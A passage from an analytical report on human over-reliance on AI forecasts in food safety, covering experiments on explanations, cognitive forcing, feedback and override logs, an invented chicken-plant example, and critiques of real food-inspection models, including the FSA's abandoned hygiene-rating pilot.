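The usual experiment also differs from a real job. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Berger and colleagues argue that people can't learn when to trust a model under these conditions, so the results are too pessimistic. They found that explanations were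 associated with losses in studies without feedback on outcomes and, tentatively, with gains in studies that provided it.

Berger and colleagues' criticism is fair, but it may do little to strengthen the case for explanations in food safety. Very few of the studies combined explanations with feedback, and none had varied feedback within the same experiment. Marusich and colleagues did tell people after every answer whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't improve accuracy, although 20 cases may be too few to learn from. More importantly, a manager who releases a contaminated batch usually gets no feedback either, so in that respect the artificial experiments resemble her job more than the criticism implies.

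The stakes also differ. Mishra and colleagues paid every participant £2.50 regardless of their answers, so checking the advice carefully earned them nothing extra. An inspector has much stronger reasons to check, as well as knowledge and evidence that the volunteers lacked. She should therefore be better at rejecting wrong forecasts, and the effect sizes in these experiments are a poor guide to what would happen in a plant. The direction of the effects seems more reliable, since the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study also followed wrong predictions with or without an explanation.

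Experts have the harder task in one respect, because the errors they need to catch are rarer. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, the AI was wrong on four questions in ten, so anyone paying attention would soon have met an error. The chicken model wrongly clears about one batch in 1,000. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people are worse at spotting things that seldom appear. Participants looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A manager checking unflagged batches for the model's misses is looking for something ten times rarer than the tools in that 1% of images.

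## Displays, procedures and training that reduce over-reliance

A food plant can change when the manager sees a forecast, what the screen shows beside it, and how she later learns whether her decision was right. Several such changes make people follow wrong forecasts less often. Some also make people reject correct forecasts more often, and in a food plant that harm can easily outweigh the benefit.

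### Thinking before seeing the forecast

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, a strategy called cognitive forcing. Some participants gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and still others saw it only if they clicked a button. People who have started working out their own answer should be more likely to compare the suggestion with it.

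Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation followed the suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share of correct choices on these questions from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI chose correctly 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

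Over all questions, people were right 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, which is no real difference. The AI was wrong on one question in four, so accuracy on the other questions must have dropped, from roughly 72% to 67%:

Without forcing: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72

With forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67

Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise note that forcing makes people rely less on right predictions as well as wrong ones.

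People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues report that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, but their numbers support this only in part. With forcing, the success rate at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong rose from 8% to 29% for those people and from 9% to 26% for everyone else.

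When people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, experts may be more likely than others to reject good advice. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) cite two studies in which radiologists who judged first made less use of AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

The three designs did not differ significantly in the experiment, but they would work very differently in the chicken plant. Showing forecasts only on request is a bad idea for a model that raises alarms. If the manager opened the forecasts for half of the batches, without knowing which were more likely to be flagged, she would see only about 45 of the 90 correct flags. A 30-second delay on each of 10,000 batches would take 83 hours a year, and she might not use that time to think about the batches.

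Judging first suits the plant better, with some changes. When 99 batches in 100 are clean, a manager who has to record a verdict on every batch will soon write "release" without looking. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to help. But if the software asks for her judgement only on flagged batches, she can infer from the request that the model has flagged the batch. The plant could also ask about an equal number of unflagged batches, chosen at random. The batches she is asked about would then have an average contamination risk of about 8%, instead of 15%.

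Her first answer can also become an anchor, as first answers did for the confident students in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment. She may therefore do better to record what she has seen, such as a dry ceiling or a drain repair at midnight, than to commit to a verdict. The note is also a record of what she knew before she saw the forecast.

### Making a check cheaper than the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced over-reliance in maze experiments without making anyone wait. Participants had to pick the real exit from four, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. In the largest mazes, a highlighted path helped people reject wrong exits, but the same path written as a list of directions ("left, up, right...") was no better than no explanation.

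In an unplanned analysis, accuracy in the large mazes also rose, so people don't seem to have rejected many right answers along with the wrong ones. This makes the measure more attractive than forcing, where it is possible.

In one version, the AI's path turned blue wherever it went through a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and the test is slightly odd because software that can detect an illegal step could withhold the answer. However, a food plant has faults that software can detect but not repair. For example, software can detect that a humidity reading has not changed for nine hours, but not determine the true humidity. If it marks the reading in red, the manager can check the sensor in a minute.

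How much time a check is worth depends on how likely it is to prevent a mistake and how bad that mistake would be. Suppose that needlessly holding a batch is as bad for the plant as losing ten hours of the manager's time, and that releasing a contaminated one is 50 times as bad. A perfect check of a flagged batch is then worth about eight and a half hours, because 85% of the time it prevents a needless hold. A perfect check of an unflagged batch is worth about 32 minutes, and a partial check that catches one in ten of the model's misses and raises no false alarms is worth about three minutes. Walking to the slicer for every unflagged batch is therefore not worthwhile if it takes ten minutes, but looking at a current photograph of the ceiling beside the forecast would be, since it takes only a few seconds.

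### Evidence for and against

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that decision-support systems should stop giving recommendations in most high-stakes work. A recommendation with reasons makes people fixate on one answer, because the reasons all favour it. He proposes instead that a person choose an option to consider and the system show the evidence for and against it.

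Miller's example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three and leaves the doctor to explore them. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the program shows her that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Trainees who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better than those who fixated on one.

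He recommends this approach for infrequent decisions, where an accountable person has time to explore. But he concedes that it will probably take more mental effort than following a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

Le and colleagues, who include Miller, tested the idea on 302 people estimating whether houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without the model's answer. The program measured each piece of evidence by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the same quantity that the officer used for the drain repair. For the chicken plant, such a display might look like this, with invented numbers:

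| Evidence | Direction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two positive drain swabs | For contamination | 4 |
| Condensation above the slicer | For contamination | 2 |
| Deep clean since the swabs | Against contamination | ½ |

Starting from odds of 1 to 99, these give odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. If the manager discovers that the crew skipped the deep clean, she can cross out the last row, which raises the odds to 8 to 99, or about 7%. As with the drain repair, the table must not count the same evidence twice.

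The model was wrong about half of the houses. On those houses, people who saw its answer agreed with it 74% of the time, while people who saw evidence for every price chose the same price as the model 53% of the time. When the model was right, the second group chose a different price more often than the first, 24% of the time compared with 18%. Both groups took about 18 minutes, so showing evidence for every price took no extra time.

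The trade-off would be worse with a more accurate model. If people chose the right answer every time they newly rejected a wrong one, they would gain 20.6 correct decisions per 100 wrong answers from the model and lose 6.6 per 100 right ones. That assumption is generous, because rejecting one of three options still leaves two. Even so, the losses would outweigh the gains if the model were right more than about 76% of the time.

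The same shift would do serious harm in the chicken plant. Among unflagged batches, a manager who had always followed the model would now catch 2 of the model's 10 misses but needlessly hold about 620 clean batches, when 2 catches justify only 100 needless holds. A real manager would be more selective, but a plant should not adopt a measure just because it lowered over-reliance in an experiment where the AI was wrong half the time.

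Misleading evidence also remained a problem. For one house whose true price was high, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and everyone chose medium. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested Miller's approach separately and found that it did not improve decisions.

When a manager is deciding whether to hold or release a batch, the plant should probably keep the probability on the screen, because the manager has to compare it with a threshold. With only two options, evidence for one is evidence against the other. Miller's approach looks more useful for finding the source of contamination, where the manager has days to ask about the drain, the slicer and the carts in turn.

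### Evidence on the same screen

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, January 2026) examined whether people look at evidence when it is easy to reach. In the study, 208 lay people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as one about whether a windmill can ever generate the energy used to build it. Everyone saw the verdict and the AI's certainty, and could open the two documents behind the verdict without leaving the page. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw one of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

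Participants used correct verdicts 73% of the time and wrong ones 36% of the time, and the type of explanation did not significantly affect either rate. They named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more often than anything else. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which people clicked on source links only 22–28% of the time.

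The explanations did reduce how much people read. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. This may have been harmless, since those groups did not use wrong verdicts significantly more often. But the explanations cited the documents closely, and the researchers had edited them for quality. A fluent summary that left out an inconvenient swab result could do more harm.

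Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance. Participants also faced no penalty for choosing "do more research". They chose it for 27% of the AI's correct verdicts, and in a plant each of those choices would mean a delay or another test. The researchers had also changed the task after early participants read the documents and largely ignored the AI, which gives little reason to think those participants needed an explanation of it.

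The study is still a good reason for a plant to put swab records and cleaning times beside the forecast, or at most one click away. The screen should also link to records that the model doesn't use, such as the log of last night's repairs, to help staff decide whether to override the forecast.

### Finding out who was right

People could also learn from experience when to follow a model, if somebody told them how each case turned out. Berger and colleagues looked for signs of this in the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. They compared the performance of people with AI to that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, in standard deviations:

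| Studies with explanations | Difference from the better one alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback on outcomes | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback on outcomes | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Feedback made a large difference when it came with explanations, but no clear difference without them. This makes sense because a manager may learn from an explanation that humidity drove the forecast, but she can learn only from results that such forecasts are often wrong.

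However, the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both feedback and explanations. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the comparison is between studies, and those with feedback may also have used easier tasks or better explanations. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

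Researchers also warn that feedback helps less when it is noisy or late. In a food plant it is usually both, and it may not come at all. If 1% of batches are contaminated, a manager who judges 30 batches, about as many as in a typical experiment, has a 74% chance of seeing no contaminated ones.

A plant can train a manager on an archive of past batches with reliable laboratory results. She judges each batch with the forecast and explanation in front of her, then sees the result. The plant can include every missed hazard it has on record, but it then has to tell her the true rate of missed hazards, or she will think that a large share of all-clears are wrong.

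For current batches, managers learn more from group results than from single ones. If the screen shows that 15 of the last 100 flagged batches were contaminated, a manager who has just held ten clean ones can see that her run of false alarms is not unusual.

### Practice on planted errors

An archive contains only the errors that occurred, but a trainer can add others by fixing a humidity sensor's reading at its average, attaching last month's swabs to today's batch, or showing forecasts from a model trained without data from the new slicer. The manager says whether she would trust the forecast and what she would check. The trainer then reveals the fault, so she sees what a faulty forecast looks like before she encounters one at work.

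The evidence that practising with an AI that makes mistakes reduces over-reliance is indirect. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' main experiments, everyone first practised with such an AI and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Early volunteers had behaved erratically without practice. But the main experiments had no group that skipped it, so they can't show how much of the participants' later caution came from practice.

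When managers practice finding faulty forecasts, their score should count false suspicions as well as detected faults. In a session of 20 forecasts with 5 faults, a manager who distrusts every forecast finds all 5 without learning to tell faulty forecasts from sound ones. Some of the sound forecasts should look odd, such as a high probability of contamination on a line that is normally clean.

Planting errors during real production is riskier. A false all-clear on a contaminated batch could reach customers, and false alarms would lead the manager to ignore flags. If a factory does it at all, the software should reveal the planted error as soon as she has answered, before anyone moves the batch.

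### Random checks of all-clears

Managers learn to trust the model's all-clears because they rarely hear about the wrong ones. Random tests of unflagged batches would correct this, but slowly. At 200 tests a year, the plant would find a miss roughly every five years, even with a perfect test.

The plant can find more misses by choosing most of the batches it tests from those just below the threshold. Suppose that 6 of the year's 10 misses are among the 400 unflagged batches with the highest forecasts. If the plant tests 150 of those and 50 of the rest, it will find about two misses a year. It has to keep testing some of the rest because a dead sensor or a new supplier could produce misses with very low forecasts.

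Random checks can also cover inputs, which go wrong more often than batches do. If one batch in 50 has a faulty reading, someone who compares the readings for 200 batches a year with conditions in the room will find about four faults. These checks give staff quick and reliable feedback on part of the forecast.

Managers might also look more carefully if they know that someone may check an all-clear. Higher pay reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, but it is unclear whether the prospect of an occasional check would work as well.

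### What an override log can show

Many plants could easily count how often staff override the model, but they would learn very little from that count alone. Suppose the model misses 10 contaminated batches out of 10,000. A manager who always follows the model releases all 10, while a manager who overrides it only to catch those misses releases none. Their override rates are 0% and 0.1%, which both look like zero on a chart.

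A low override rate can mean that the model is good, that nobody is checking it, or that overriding it requires a phone call to a supervisor, so it can't show that the model deserves trust or that people trust it too much. A higher rate is also ambiguous. A perfect manager would override the model 505 times a year, releasing the 495 clean batches it flagged and holding the 10 contaminated batches it missed. A manager who released 505 flagged batches at random would have the same override rate but let through about 88 contaminated batches, including the 10 the model missed.

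A log becomes informative when it includes reasons and results. Suppose a manager decides to release 60 flagged batches in a year, writes down why each time, and the plant then tests all 60:

| Reason for the override | Batches | Contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Found a faulty sensor | 40 | 0 |
| Batch looked fine | 20 | 3 |

Overall, 5% of the batches she wanted to release were contaminated. That is lower than the 15% for all flagged batches, so she has some ability to spot false alarms, but it is above the plant's 2% threshold. The second row accounts for the whole problem, because 3 of its 20 batches (15%) were contaminated, the same rate she could expect from picking flagged batches at random.

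The first row is promising, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. To be reasonably sure that such batches are below the 2% threshold, the plant would need about 150 in a row without contamination, which would take almost four years at this rate. Until then, it should keep testing them before release.

A manager who overrides the forecast has to write down her reason before she sees the laboratory result, or she will be tempted to improve it in hindsight. Reviewers of the log should also not treat every bad result as misconduct. If every unlucky override leads to a reprimand, staff will stop overriding, and the plant will lose the knowledge it wanted from them.

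### A procedure for the chicken plant

The plant could combine looking first, random checks and an override log as follows. Nobody has tested this combination, so the last step includes a reason to drop part of it.

1. **Look first.** For the 585 flagged batches a year and 585 unflagged ones chosen at random, the screen asks the manager what she has seen on the line before it shows the forecast. At three minutes each, this takes a little over an hour a week.
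2. **Decide and record.** The screen then shows the forecast, the threshold, the dates of the inputs and a photograph of the slicing room. She holds or releases the batch. If she departs from the recommended action, she writes one sentence about what she knows that the model doesn't.
3. **Test.** The laboratory tests every flagged batch that she wants to release, before it leaves. It also tests 200 unflagged batches a year, mostly from just below the threshold.
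4. **Review.** Each month, someone other than the manager compares the overrides with the results, reason by reason, and goes through them with her. If she now wants to release a larger share of the contaminated flagged batches than she did before the plant introduced the first step, the plant should drop that step.

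## Explanations in food safety models

The chicken plant is invented, but regulators and researchers have built real models to predict problems with food, and many of these come with explanations, usually SHAP charts. An explanation is useful if it lets an officer do something she couldn't do with the forecast alone. Most of the published explanations do badly by that standard.

### Which restaurant to inspect first

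Local councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland inspect food businesses and rate their hygiene from 0 to 5, where 3 or more counts as compliant. The number of businesses waiting for a first inspection grew steadily during the pandemic. The UK's Food Standards Agency (FSA) therefore paid the technology company Cognizant to build a model that predicts the rating a waiting business will get. The FSA's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*, an entry in the government's register of public-sector algorithms, describes how the model works.

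The model is a large collection of decision trees that uses about 120 pieces of data on each business. The FSA's records supply the type of business and the average rating in its council area. The 2011 census supplies data on the neighbourhood's population and economy, and the mapping company HERE supplies details such as opening hours. *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned*, an online article based on Freedom of Information requests, reports that the census data included residents' country of birth, passport and language. The HERE data also appears to have shown whether an outlet served Chinese, Asian, Middle Eastern or Indian food.

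All of this describes only the kind of business and its surroundings, because nobody has inspected the kitchen yet. Two similar takeaways on the same street would get nearly the same forecast even if one owner had run spotless restaurants for 20 years.

Officers could see the forecasts as a list, on a map or in a downloaded file. Each entry gave the business's name, type and postcode, its predicted rating, whether the model predicted it would comply, and the probability that it would. The probability is the most useful of these for deciding whom to visit first. If the cut-off for "compliant" is 50%, businesses with probabilities of 49% and 2% both appear as non-compliant, although the second needs a visit much more urgently.

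The listed outputs don't include reasons for individual forecasts, though the developers did examine such reasons. The Food Standards Agency's June 2023 case study, *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept*, reports that the developers assessed the importance of inputs both for single predictions and for the model as a whole. They also used Fairlearn, a tool that compares a model's errors across groups.

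### Would reasons have helped the officers?

Suppose a model forecasts a 40% chance that a takeaway will comply, based mainly on its cuisine and the census figures for its area. Before she visits, an officer could notice that the register lists a bakery as a takeaway, or that the census figures were 11 years old when the pilot began, but she can't check much else. The explanation also doesn't identify anything to inspect on the premises, such as a fridge or a sink.

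An officer deciding whether to override the model needs to know which of her reasons it already uses. According to the Food Standards Agency, councils setting priorities generally consider the type of food and how the business handles it, the operator's history, the structure of the premises, how widely the business distributes its food, and whether it serves priority groups. The model uses the type of business, but the published list of its data doesn't mention the operator's history. An officer who remembers that the owner's last café got a hygiene rating of 1 therefore has new evidence, and should move the business up the list. If she moves it up because takeaways often do badly, she is counting the type of business twice. A one-page list of the model's inputs would be enough for her to tell the difference.

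Like the chicken model, this one doesn't predict harm. If poor hygiene in a care home would do ten times as much harm as in a sweet shop, she should visit the care home first even if its chance of failing is 10% and the shop's is 40%.

Individual reasons would also have shown officers possible bias in the forecasts. An officer who read "lower probability of compliance: many residents born abroad" would have found it hard to defend an early visit on that ground. According to *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned*, the agency itself had "ethical concerns" that data on demographics and types of food could lead to bias against certain businesses. Fairlearn measures such bias better, since it compares errors over many businesses, but officers who saw the reasons in a chart might have objected sooner.

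### The recorded risk of automation bias

The Food Standards Agency identified both automation bias and its opposite, distrust of the system, as risks. Its main safeguard was written guidance that officers must not prioritise a business solely because of the prediction. Officers received a user guide with answers to common questions, but no training. Jabbour and colleagues' study of withheld predictions suggests that written warnings are a weak safeguard.

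The agency also recognised that an inspector who has seen a predicted rating may view the business differently before the full inspection. This is arguably the more serious risk, because it affects the evidence as well as the decision. If an inspector expects a 2, she may search harder and give a borderline kitchen a 2 instead of a 3, which makes the forecast look correct. Users could also feed inspection results back into the system to improve the model, so it could have learned from ratings that its own forecasts had influenced.

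A council could prevent this by showing the forecasts only to whoever plans the visits, not to the inspector. That would be difficult in a small council where one person does both jobs.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot began in April 2022. *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned* reports that it lasted six weeks, involved 15 local authorities and was part of a £100,000 trial. The agency planned to collect feedback on time saved, how useful the forecasts were for setting priorities, screen design, guidance, and the need for a Welsh version. This feedback would show whether officers liked the system, but not whether they followed it when it was wrong.

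The agency never put the model into live use. The Food Standards Agency case study attributes this to "multiple reasons and competing priorities". The Freedom of Information account, which is more specific but second-hand, cites the ethical concerns and says that many councils had found their own ways to deal with the backlog. Neither source says that the forecasts were inaccurate or that officers relied on them too much, so the decision to stop is not evidence for or against explaining forecasts.

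The case study mentions that stakeholders evaluated the predictions in different ways, which can easily lead to a dispute. If the model predicts a 4 and the inspector awards a 3, the forecast is wrong for a council that compares exact ratings but right for one that checks only whether the business complied.

The public record has also become misleading. The version published in February 2024 still describes the model as entering a testing phase, although the agency had reported eight months earlier that the model would not go live. A restaurant owner who checked the record to see whether an algorithm had affected her inspection would have got the wrong impression.

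### A grade predicted from the inspection that produced it

Sari, Bader-El-Den and Ince (2026), in *Explainable Transformer-Based Modelling for Pathogen-Oriented Food Safety Inspection Grade Prediction*, report much higher accuracy. They used 143,601 inspection records from New York State to predict whether a food business was graded A, B or C. Their best model, a language model called RoBERTa, was correct about 96% of the time. It used the inspector's notes on what was wrong, along with details such as location, type of business and date.

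The notes that the model reads and the grade that it predicts come from the same inspection. In the State of New York's *Food Safety Inspections*, the dataset behind the study, each row contains one inspection date, one grade and one description of a deficiency. The grade also follows from what the inspector found. According to Newsday, an A means no critical deficiencies, a B means that the store corrected its critical deficiencies during the inspection, and a C means that it didn't or couldn't. The model therefore uses an inspector's findings to work out a grade already based on them, which is useful for some purposes but isn't a forecast.

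The task may be even easier than it sounds. According to Newsday's *Supermarket Inspections*, a database of store grades, the state had stopped listing non-critical violations at stores that also had critical ones. If that was still true of the records in the study, the notes describe only non-critical violations at A stores and only critical ones at B and C stores. A program could then identify the A stores just by learning which violations count as critical.

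The explanation is a SHAP chart of single words and short phrases. "Rodents", "mold" and "leaking" move the prediction towards a C, while "clean" and "corrected on site" move it towards an A. The chart gives inspectors no new information, because they wrote these words themselves.

The chart is also weak evidence about the model, because Sari and colleagues describe its values as "simulated", yet they treat it as confirmation that the model uses sensible features. Simulated values would show what a sensible model might do, not what this one did, so the chart would be plausible without any evidence that it is faithful. One result is also odd. Under the state's rules, correcting a critical deficiency on site earns a B, so the phrase should not point so clearly to an A.

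The model could still help a supervisor find grading mistakes. Suppose an inspector writes "mouse droppings on bread shelf, not corrected" and enters an A by accident. The model predicts a C and highlights "droppings". The supervisor can read the sentence and correct the grade in seconds. The explanation works well here because the note contains everything she needs to verify it.

The researchers could make the model forecast grades by pairing each note with the grade from the same store's next inspection. An inspector who read "Mouse droppings, March" would then know where to look first. Accuracy would almost certainly fall, because a store can get rid of its mice between visits, but the lower figure would be the relevant one for planning inspections.

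### Food alerts and seafood imports

Sari and colleagues also describe an earlier model that classifies warnings in the EU's Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed. National authorities use this system to warn each other about dangerous products. The model was up to 97–98% accurate, and SHAP attributed its "serious" classifications mainly to hazards such as Salmonella, Listeria and aflatoxins (poisons made by moulds).

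This has the same weakness as the New York chart. An authority sends an alert after finding a problem, and the alert normally names the hazard, so an officer doesn't need SHAP to learn that Salmonella is serious. She might use the model to sort a long queue of alerts or find misclassified ones. But a low attribution for temperature control doesn't mean that refrigeration matters little. Poor refrigeration may have let the Salmonella multiply, even if mentioning the temperature adds little to the classification once the alert names Salmonella.

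By contrast, a model by Khoeurn and colleagues does make forecasts. It predicts which consignments of seafood imported to South Korea will fail inspection before anyone inspects them. Its AUC was 87%, meaning that a randomly chosen consignment that failed had an 87% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one that passed. SHAP identified the season, the exporting country and characteristics of the importer as important to its predictions.

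An officer at the port can use these reasons to decide what to look up. If the importer's record raised the forecast, she can check whether the earlier failures involved the same product. If the season raised it, she has nothing to check. Because all three reasons describe other shipments, they can justify taking a sample but not rejecting the consignment. She needs the laboratory result to reject it.

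### A largest SHAP value of 0.0091

In *Ensemble Learning Based on Bagging and Hybrid Sampling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further than most by drawing advice for inspectors from their SHAP values. Their model sorts Chinese food samples into high, medium and low risk using eight inputs, including food category, packaging, production month, shelf life and storage conditions. Storage conditions had the largest average attribution (0.0091), followed by production month (0.0054).

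If these numbers are on the probability scale, storage conditions moved a prediction by an average of 0.9 percentage points. A small average can hide large effects. Storage might move every prediction by 0.9 points, or it might move one in 50 by 45 points and the rest not at all. To know how much storage affected the prediction for a particular carton of fish, an inspector would need the attribution for that carton.

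A bigger problem is what the model predicts. All 792 samples in the data had already failed an inspection. The model estimates how serious a failure is, not how likely one is, while an inspector choosing what to sample needs to know both. Here are two invented foods:

| | Samples that fail | Failures that are high-risk | High-risk failures per 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food X | 1% | 30% | 3 |
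| Food Y | 10% | 5% | 5 |

A model trained only on failures would rank food X first because food X's failures are more often serious, but the inspector would find a greater number of dangerous products by sampling food Y. Li and colleagues nevertheless suggest that regulators use the model's probabilities to decide where to concentrate inspections.

Some of their advice doesn't follow from the attributions either. They recommend extra attention to products near the end of their shelf life. But the model's input is the total shelf life, in three bands from under six months to over 18 months, and doesn't include how much of that time remains. They also recommend more inspections in summer because products made in hot months were more often high-risk. But the input is the month of production, and a jar made in July may still be on sale in February.

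The advice about storage sounds the most reasonable, and it shows why plausibility is a poor test. Li and colleagues say that businesses with weak temperature control should get more inspections. The high-risk failures in their data were mainly lead, natural toxins such as aflatoxin, and residues of pesticides and veterinary drugs. Bad storage can let moulds produce aflatoxin, but it can't put lead into food. Lead and drug residues may simply be more common in foods that are stored in a certain way. An inspector could still use storage to help decide what to sample, but better temperature control would not remove the lead.

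The evidence on accuracy is also limited. The main test included only 11 high-risk samples, and the model found eight of them (73%). With so few samples, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 39% and 94%.

Li and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold in risky periods to catch more dangerous samples, but their results indicate that this wouldn't catch more. The model found eight of the 11 high-risk samples (73%) at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it must have given those eight probabilities above 0.9 and the other three 0.1 or less. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 only produced more false alarms. An inspector would learn more from this than from the SHAP chart, because she would see that the model can be confidently wrong about a dangerous product.

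### Are records enough without reasons?

Food companies could perhaps do without explanations that help so little. Yeşil (2026) takes roughly this position in *A Preliminary Food–AI Readiness Framework for AI-Enabled Hyperspectral Systems*, a review of cameras that look for moulds and their toxins in grain and nuts. These cameras record light at many wavelengths for each point in an image, and a model looks for patterns that suggest contamination. For high-stakes uses, Yeşil's proposed checklist for judging whether a system is ready requires records that allow an audit. It lists explanations computed after the prediction, such as SHAP charts, as desirable, depending on the use.

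The records would cover every version of the data, model, threshold, calibration and software. They are most valuable when something has gone wrong. If people fall ill in March, an investigator can discover from the records that a technician raised the threshold in January, which a chart of important wavelengths would not show. The company can then recall everything that has passed since the change.

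Whether the rest of Yeşil's position holds depends on the decision. Yeşil is clearly right about machines that sort single kernels on a fast-moving belt. Nobody has time to read a reason for each kernel, so testing and good records are the only realistic safeguards.

A grain store that holds back a load of maize and sends a sample to a laboratory hardly needs to know why the model flagged the load, because the laboratory will measure the toxin. But contamination is often confined to a small share of the kernels, so it would help to know where the suspect ones are. If one kernel in 1,000 is contaminated, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none (0.999⁵⁰⁰). A map of the suspect kernels would let staff take the sample from the right place.

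The position is least convincing when a manager has to decide whether to release a load that the camera has passed but that smells musty. She needs to know whether the model detects mould or toxin, because mouldy grain can be below the legal limit for toxins and grain that looks sound can exceed it. In one study that Yeşil describes, models detected 92% of wheat kernels damaged by the mould Fusarium, but only 77% of those with the toxin it produces. She also needs to know whether anyone has tested the model on this variety of grain and with this camera. In another study, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.7% on an independent test.

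An audit file may contain all of these facts, but they help her only if she sees them on the screen before she decides. Yeşil's checklist covers the choice of reference test and performance on new material, so the disagreement is partly about the meaning of "explanation". Heat maps and SHAP charts can reasonably be optional, but a short statement of what the model measures and where it has been wrong should be required.

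Charts can help a developer see that a model relies on the wrong signal, such as the lighting in one laboratory. For example, if the most important wavelengths are those that water absorbs, the model may be measuring moisture. Charts are much less useful to a grain handler, because a heat map over a shrivelled patch looks convincing whether the model has detected toxin or only damage. Testing the system with another camera and on another harvest is a better way to check whether it relies on the wrong signal.

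Good records also don't make a model accurate. Of the 17 imaging studies Yeşil classified, 13 were at the laboratory proof-of-concept stage and four were at the next stage, as candidates for screening. None had the independent evidence needed to go further. Yeşil did the coding alone and describes the checklist as preliminary, so its division of items into mandatory and desirable is a considered judgement rather than an experimental result.

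### What a workshop of inspectors and businesses expected

At a workshop in June 2025, the FSA's Science Council, a group of independent experts, asked food businesses, regulators, auditors, academics and technology developers what they thought would go wrong with AI. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* reports that they discussed four uses: assessing the safety of manufactured foods, preparing documents for certification, finding disease in abattoirs, and checking import papers at ports.

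Participants repeatedly expressed the fear that AI would create a false sense of security. One said that AI gives an answer and people "do not give enough thought" to it. Participants also worried that a badly run business could use AI to write an impressive safety plan that nobody on site follows or understands.

According to the FSA Science Council report, a temperature log written in the same pen across several shifts may have been filled in all at once. An AI program that extracts only the numbers would report that every reading was below 5°C, and could correctly explain this by listing the readings. An auditor who saw only that summary would miss the unchanged pen, so she would still need the original page, however well the summary was explained.

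### Gradual transfer of decisions in abattoirs

Inspectors in abattoirs examine animals and carcasses for signs of disease, and a camera system could do this too. Participants feared "automation creep", in which the system gradually takes over decisions without anyone authorising it. For example, an inspector might begin by examining every carcass, then look closely only at the ones the camera flags, and later take on other duties because it flags so few.

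If an inspector stops examining carcasses that the camera doesn't flag, many more diseased ones can get through without anyone noticing. Suppose the camera misses 5% of diseased carcasses, the inspector misses 10%, and their errors are independent. Of 1,000 diseased carcasses, the two together miss 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5. If the inspector examines only flagged carcasses, all 50 that the camera misses get through. The number of flags stays the same, so nothing on the screen shows this tenfold increase, and explanations that come only with flags can't help.

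Participants proposed a "two in a box" arrangement, in which an inspector and the system work together, with defined limits beyond which only a person may decide. They also wanted inspectors to review the system's decisions in trials lasting at least six months, long enough to include rare diseases. Both proposals are sensible, but the first works only if the inspector still looks at unflagged carcasses, which takes time that somebody has to pay for.

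### A button for disagreeing

Participants wanted users to be able to challenge an AI's output, ask for its evidence and correct it. One added that the system should log who uses the "challenge button" and how often. The FSA Science Council recommends that the FSA monitor AI systems over time, and suggests watching how often people override or challenge them and whether people are verifying less.

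A log of challenges, like the override log at the chicken plant, is of little use without the results of those challenges. The Council's other proposal, to log the AI's output separately from the human decision, is more clearly useful because it lets an investigator see whether the system or the inspector cleared a carcass.

The Council also wants people to make all safety-critical decisions, and wants those decisions to be explainable and traceable. This can be compatible with Yeşil's view that reasons from the model are optional, because a person can explain her decision even when nobody can explain the model. For example, she can fully justify rejecting a load by saying that the camera flagged it and the laboratory found twice the permitted level of aflatoxin. The two positions differ over releasing a load, because the fact that the camera passed it is a much weaker reason.

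### Where explanations look most promising

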